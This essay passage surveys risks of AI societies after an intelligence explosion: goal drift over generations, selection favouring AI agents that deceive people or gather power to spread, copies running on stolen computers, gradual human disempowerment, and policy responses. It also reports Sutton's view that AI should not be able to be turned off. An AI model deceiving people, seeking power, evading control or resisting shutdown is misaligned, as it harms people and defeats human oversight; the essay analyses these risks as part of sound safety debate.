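| How each generation gets its goals | Left after 10 generations | Left after 100 |
|---|---|---|
| From the generation before, with 99% passed on | 90% | 37% |
| The same, but each generation also recovers a tenth of what was missing | 94% | 91% |
| From the original statement of the goals, with 99% accuracy | 99% | 99% |

The last row is like photocopying the original page each time instead of the latest copy. Developers can do something similar by keeping a written statement of a model's intended values and training every generation on it. That works only as long as someone can check whether the new model has adopted those values and doesn't just describe them well. Checking becomes harder as the models become more capable than the people or older models evaluating them.

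The closest thing to evidence on how well a model's goals survive over generations comes from Hintze's lineage that carried facts with no effect on selection. About 0.1% of the lines changed per step. But those were lines of text in tiny models, and nobody has measured how well a leading model's goals survive even ten generations.

Drift also counts as a loss only if the starting point was accurate. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, although most had caused no known harm. Perfect copying would preserve whatever faults caused those incidents.

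Permanently fixing a machine society's goals would preserve the moral mistakes of the people who wrote them, a problem *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls value lock-in. If such a society had enforced the values European governments held in 1700 ever since, slavery would still be legal. A good arrangement would have to let goals improve while preventing them from drifting, and nobody has a precise test for telling improvement from drift.

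### Copies that are good at spreading

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition could make AI systems worse for people even if nobody wants that. AI systems will vary, later systems will inherit many of their traits, and some kinds will spread more than others. If deceiving people or gathering power helps a system spread, such systems will become more common. Companies and armies that refuse to use them may lose to those that do.

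Suppose 1% of agents ignore people's interests whenever that helps them spread, and each leaves 10% more copies per generation than each of the other agents. Even if no individual agent changes its behavior, they make up half the population after about 48 generations and 99% after about 97.

The best reply is that people do most of the copying. Companies decide which models to run and customers decide which ones to pay for, so AI systems that serve people well get copied more. Dogs became friendlier than their wolf ancestors because people chose which ones to keep. Developers can also copy weights exactly, which prevents small inherited differences from accumulating, and they can retrain an entire population long before 48 generations have passed.

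This reply is convincing where people control the copying and can recognise what is good for them. But customers may prefer a flattering model to a truthful one, just as people spend hours on apps and later regret it. And if the copies run on stolen computers, or on machines owned by other AI systems, no person chooses which models are copied the way a dog breeder chooses which dogs to breed. The self-sustaining society described in premise 5 would always be in that situation unless it had its own rules about who may reproduce.

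### Losing influence without a revolt

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could also lose control to machines that obey every instruction. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. AI systems could take over these roles one at a time, and an institution that refused to use them might fall behind its competitors. Institutions that no longer needed people would have less reason to look after them, and people would have fewer ways to pressure institutions into doing so.

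The shift to such a society could feel like progress even as people lost influence. Suppose people start out with all of an economy's income, and output then doubles every year while their income grows by 10% a year. After five years they are 61% richer, but output has grown 32-fold, so their share of income has fallen to 5%. They could buy more than before and still lose every contest that depends on money, such as lobbying or bidding for land.

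A reasonable objection is that influence doesn't have to come from work. Children and retired people don't earn wages, yet the law protects them and many own property. If everyone owned a share of the machines, or governments taxed the machines' output and paid the revenue to citizens, people could keep their income and their votes.

However, the people who now protect children and pensioners are mostly workers, voters and soldiers whose cooperation the state needs. A government that raised its revenue from machines and policed its streets with robots could ignore an election more easily. Ownership and voting rights would therefore help most if people secured them before losing their bargaining power.

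Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, would avoid the problem by not treating AI as separate from people. In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he argues that this separation makes systems dangerous and unproductive, and that human collectives have been a form of superintelligence for thousands of years. O'Neill and colleagues similarly favour tools that increase people's autonomy rather than agents that act by themselves. Such choices would preserve human influence for a time, but a company that made them would still have to compete with one that didn't.

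Even people who kept their income might lose their sense of purpose if machines did everything better. *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls this an "ikigai risk", after a Japanese word for what makes life worth living. This seems less serious than losing political power. People still enjoy playing chess although computers have beaten the best players for decades, and people with secure incomes and rights would at least be free to look for new purposes.

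### Who controls the first systems

If progress accelerates, a small lead can become a very large one. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. Its systems are 1.4 times as capable as the rival's if capability doubles every six months, 8 times if it doubles every month, and about 8,000 times if it doubles every week. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* warns that such a lead could become decisive and weaken the checks and balances within and between states. Even the prospect of a decisive lead could start a war, because a rival might prefer to attack before the lead becomes decisive.

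A software lead might not last, though. Rivals can hire the leader's staff, copy its methods or steal its weights. If the returns to research are below 1, the leader slows down and the others catch up. The leader also depends on chips and factories that other companies and countries control, and building its own would take years.

The more lasting danger is that AI frees rulers from depending on people who can refuse orders. Even dictators have needed thousands of people to run offices and carry weapons. Obedient AI systems would do this work without refusing, and they could also watch anyone who objected. Good control of AI is therefore a problem as well as a solution, because a system that perfectly follows its owner's instructions will also carry out harmful ones.

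Giving everyone access to the most powerful systems would spread power more widely, but it would also help anyone who wanted to make a dangerous virus. The paper that GovAI summarises proposes a middle course, in which governments would ensure that AI follows the law and give citizens and every branch of government the means to detect and contest unlawful uses.

### Minds that can copy themselves

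If some AI systems can suffer or enjoy their lives, their interests probably count morally too. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider the consequences in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). Many familiar rules assume that people reproduce slowly and that no one can simply create a fellow citizen.

Voting is the clearest example. A city with a million human voters might give an equal vote to each of 1,000 digital minds. If those minds doubled in number every day, they would outnumber the human voters in ten days, and whoever paid for the computers could win any election.

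The city could allow each original mind one vote and make its copies share it. But then a thousand copies with different experiences, each able to suffer as much as a person, would have a thousandth of a vote each. Limiting copying instead would protect elections, but it would restrict reproduction, which people usually regard as a basic freedom. The limit on copying seems easier to defend, because it can apply before a new mind exists and so takes nothing away from that mind.

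Shulman and Bostrom also consider digital minds that get more well-being from the same resources than people do. If $1 a day gave a digital mind as much happiness as $100 gives a person, a rule of maximising total happiness would require giving all resources to the machines. Many people would take this as a reason to reject the rule. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which people keep a small share of resources, which could still make them very well off if the total were large enough.

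Sutton draws a stronger conclusion about rights. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he thinks it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that some, though not self-driving cars, might fit better as citizens than as tools. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him comparing AI to a child, whom no parent would want to be able to turn off with a button. The comparison depends on AI systems having feelings, as children do, and that is in doubt. A language model learned to write about feelings from human text, so its reports of its own feelings are poor evidence either way.

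Wrongly denying rights to digital minds and wrongly granting them could both do enormous harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a future in which trillions of artificial minds do computational work under terrible conditions, and competition between copies, as in Hanson's economy of ems, would leave them earning little more than it costs to run them. But if the machines feel nothing, giving them rights would take resources and political power from people for no one's benefit. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting early on institutions for the rights of digital beings. This is sensible because fair rules will be harder to write once billions of copies and their owners depend on the outcome.

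### Who benefits from talk of superintelligence

Some critics think that even asking about such a society does harm. James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that the companies that warn most loudly about superintelligence are also building it. He says the warnings attract investment, make the builders look indispensable, and turn public attention away from what AI already does to people.

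His examples of present harms include Amazon warehouse workers whose handheld devices plan their routes and monitor their breaks, and poorly paid content moderators who view child abuse material so that AI systems can learn to filter it. He complains that governments apply their strictest rules to large future models. One of his main examples is a 2023 US executive order, although President Trump had already revoked it in January 2025.

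O'Sullivan also disputes the idea that superintelligence is inevitable. He writes that predictions of human-level AI "in a couple of decades" have been common since the middle of the twentieth century, and that they make a choice about funding look inevitable. This is a strong reply to Sutton's four steps, three of which predict what people will do or fail to do. If enough people believed those predictions, they might stop trying to prevent the predicted outcomes.

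A company's motive for making a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* grants that companies have a reason to exaggerate, but points out that AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also think superintelligence could arrive in as little as five years. The institute campaigns on the issue, so it has an interest too. O'Sullivan called superintelligence theoretical before METR found evidence that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. That evidence makes the subject harder to dismiss as a story for investors, though it doesn't show that superintelligence is near.

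Concern about one kind of harm doesn't have to reduce concern about the other. O'Neill and colleagues describe the risks as coupled. For example, AI-generated misinformation can weaken public institutions, which then become worse at overseeing AI safety. An independent inspector with access to an AI company's records could investigate both a biased hiring system and a dangerous training run. But attention and money are limited, so O'Sullivan is right that someone has to decide how to divide them, and that the companies shouldn't decide alone.

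He accepts that abstract work on superintelligence clarified questions of control and long-term risk, and he doesn't deny the value of engaging with Bostrom's ideas. His remedies include proof of safety before deployment and international limits on the most dangerous research. Many people worried about superintelligence want similar measures.

### Calls to slow down, and replies

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The signatories included Hinton and Bengio.

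The statement would allow present models and more specialised tools, including ones that help find drugs. Its weakness is the boundary it sets at superintelligence. A developer may not know before training a model whether it will cross that boundary, and companies could automate most of AI research without crossing it.

A ban on recursive self-improvement would also have to define the term carefully. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the institute, says that pursuing fully autonomous self-improvement is probably the worst idea in human history. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out in the same article that people have for years used models to help build the next generation. A ban on all such use would outlaw ordinary programming at AI companies, so a workable rule would have to specify how much of the work people must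 still do.

The paper that GovAI summarises appeared in September 2026. Its authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Andrew Barto, who shared the Turing Award with Sutton. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) notes that the company scientists signed in a personal capacity, so the paper doesn't bind their employers.

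The authors estimate that automated research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now work on leading models. According to Olson, they also say an intelligence explosion is far from certain, and that limited computing power, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it. But if one did begin, "the window for action may close". They therefore want governments to prepare now, in three ways:

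- See what is happening, by placing auditors inside companies and requiring reports on how much research AI does and how fast models improve.
- Be able to restrain it, through safety requirements, a speed limit on capabilities, isolated computer networks and the option to shut down dangerous experiments.
- Prepare society for the effects, with emergency plans for events such as mass unemployment or the loss of control over an AI system.

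These measures would let automated research continue under supervision. The speed limit would be the hardest to enforce. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, so a regulator with the same data could not tell whether the company had broken a limit of 1.5 times.

A minimum time between generations would be easier to check. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that if every generation takes a fixed time, capability can't become infinite at a finite date, however fast the improvements grow. In the earlier example with r = 1.2, capability became infinite only because the doublings kept getting shorter. With a six-month minimum, at most two generations would fit into a year. Each could still be a very large improvement, so the rule would give people time to react but wouldn't guarantee safety.

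Amodei went less far in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Fortune reports that several other AI executives joined the call. Under his proposal, development would continue at whatever pace the companies and governments agreed on. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. OpenAI has since announced evaluators of its own, but they will not measure its rate of progress, which any agreement about pace would require.

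Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, shares 23 more ideas from the think tank IFP for dealing with automated AI research. He calls them "low-regret", meaning they should be worth having even if the worst predictions are wrong.

Opponents of a slowdown have different objections. Andreessen thinks delay kills people who could have lived. Effective accelerationists, as O'Neill and colleagues describe them, think everything good comes from growth and would let free markets direct technology, permitting nearly anything that someone will fund. O'Neill and colleagues reply that this puts blind faith in markets. Companies compete on speed and profit, and they may not bear the full consequences if something goes badly wrong for everyone else.

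*Building Political Superintelligence* dismisses an international pause as something that everyone knows will never happen, and argues instead for work on AI that strengthens democracy and keeps people free. A pause does look difficult, since each country gains by continuing while the others stop. But countries are more likely to agree if they can verify that others are complying, and the September paper recommends that governments develop the tools for that before they need them.
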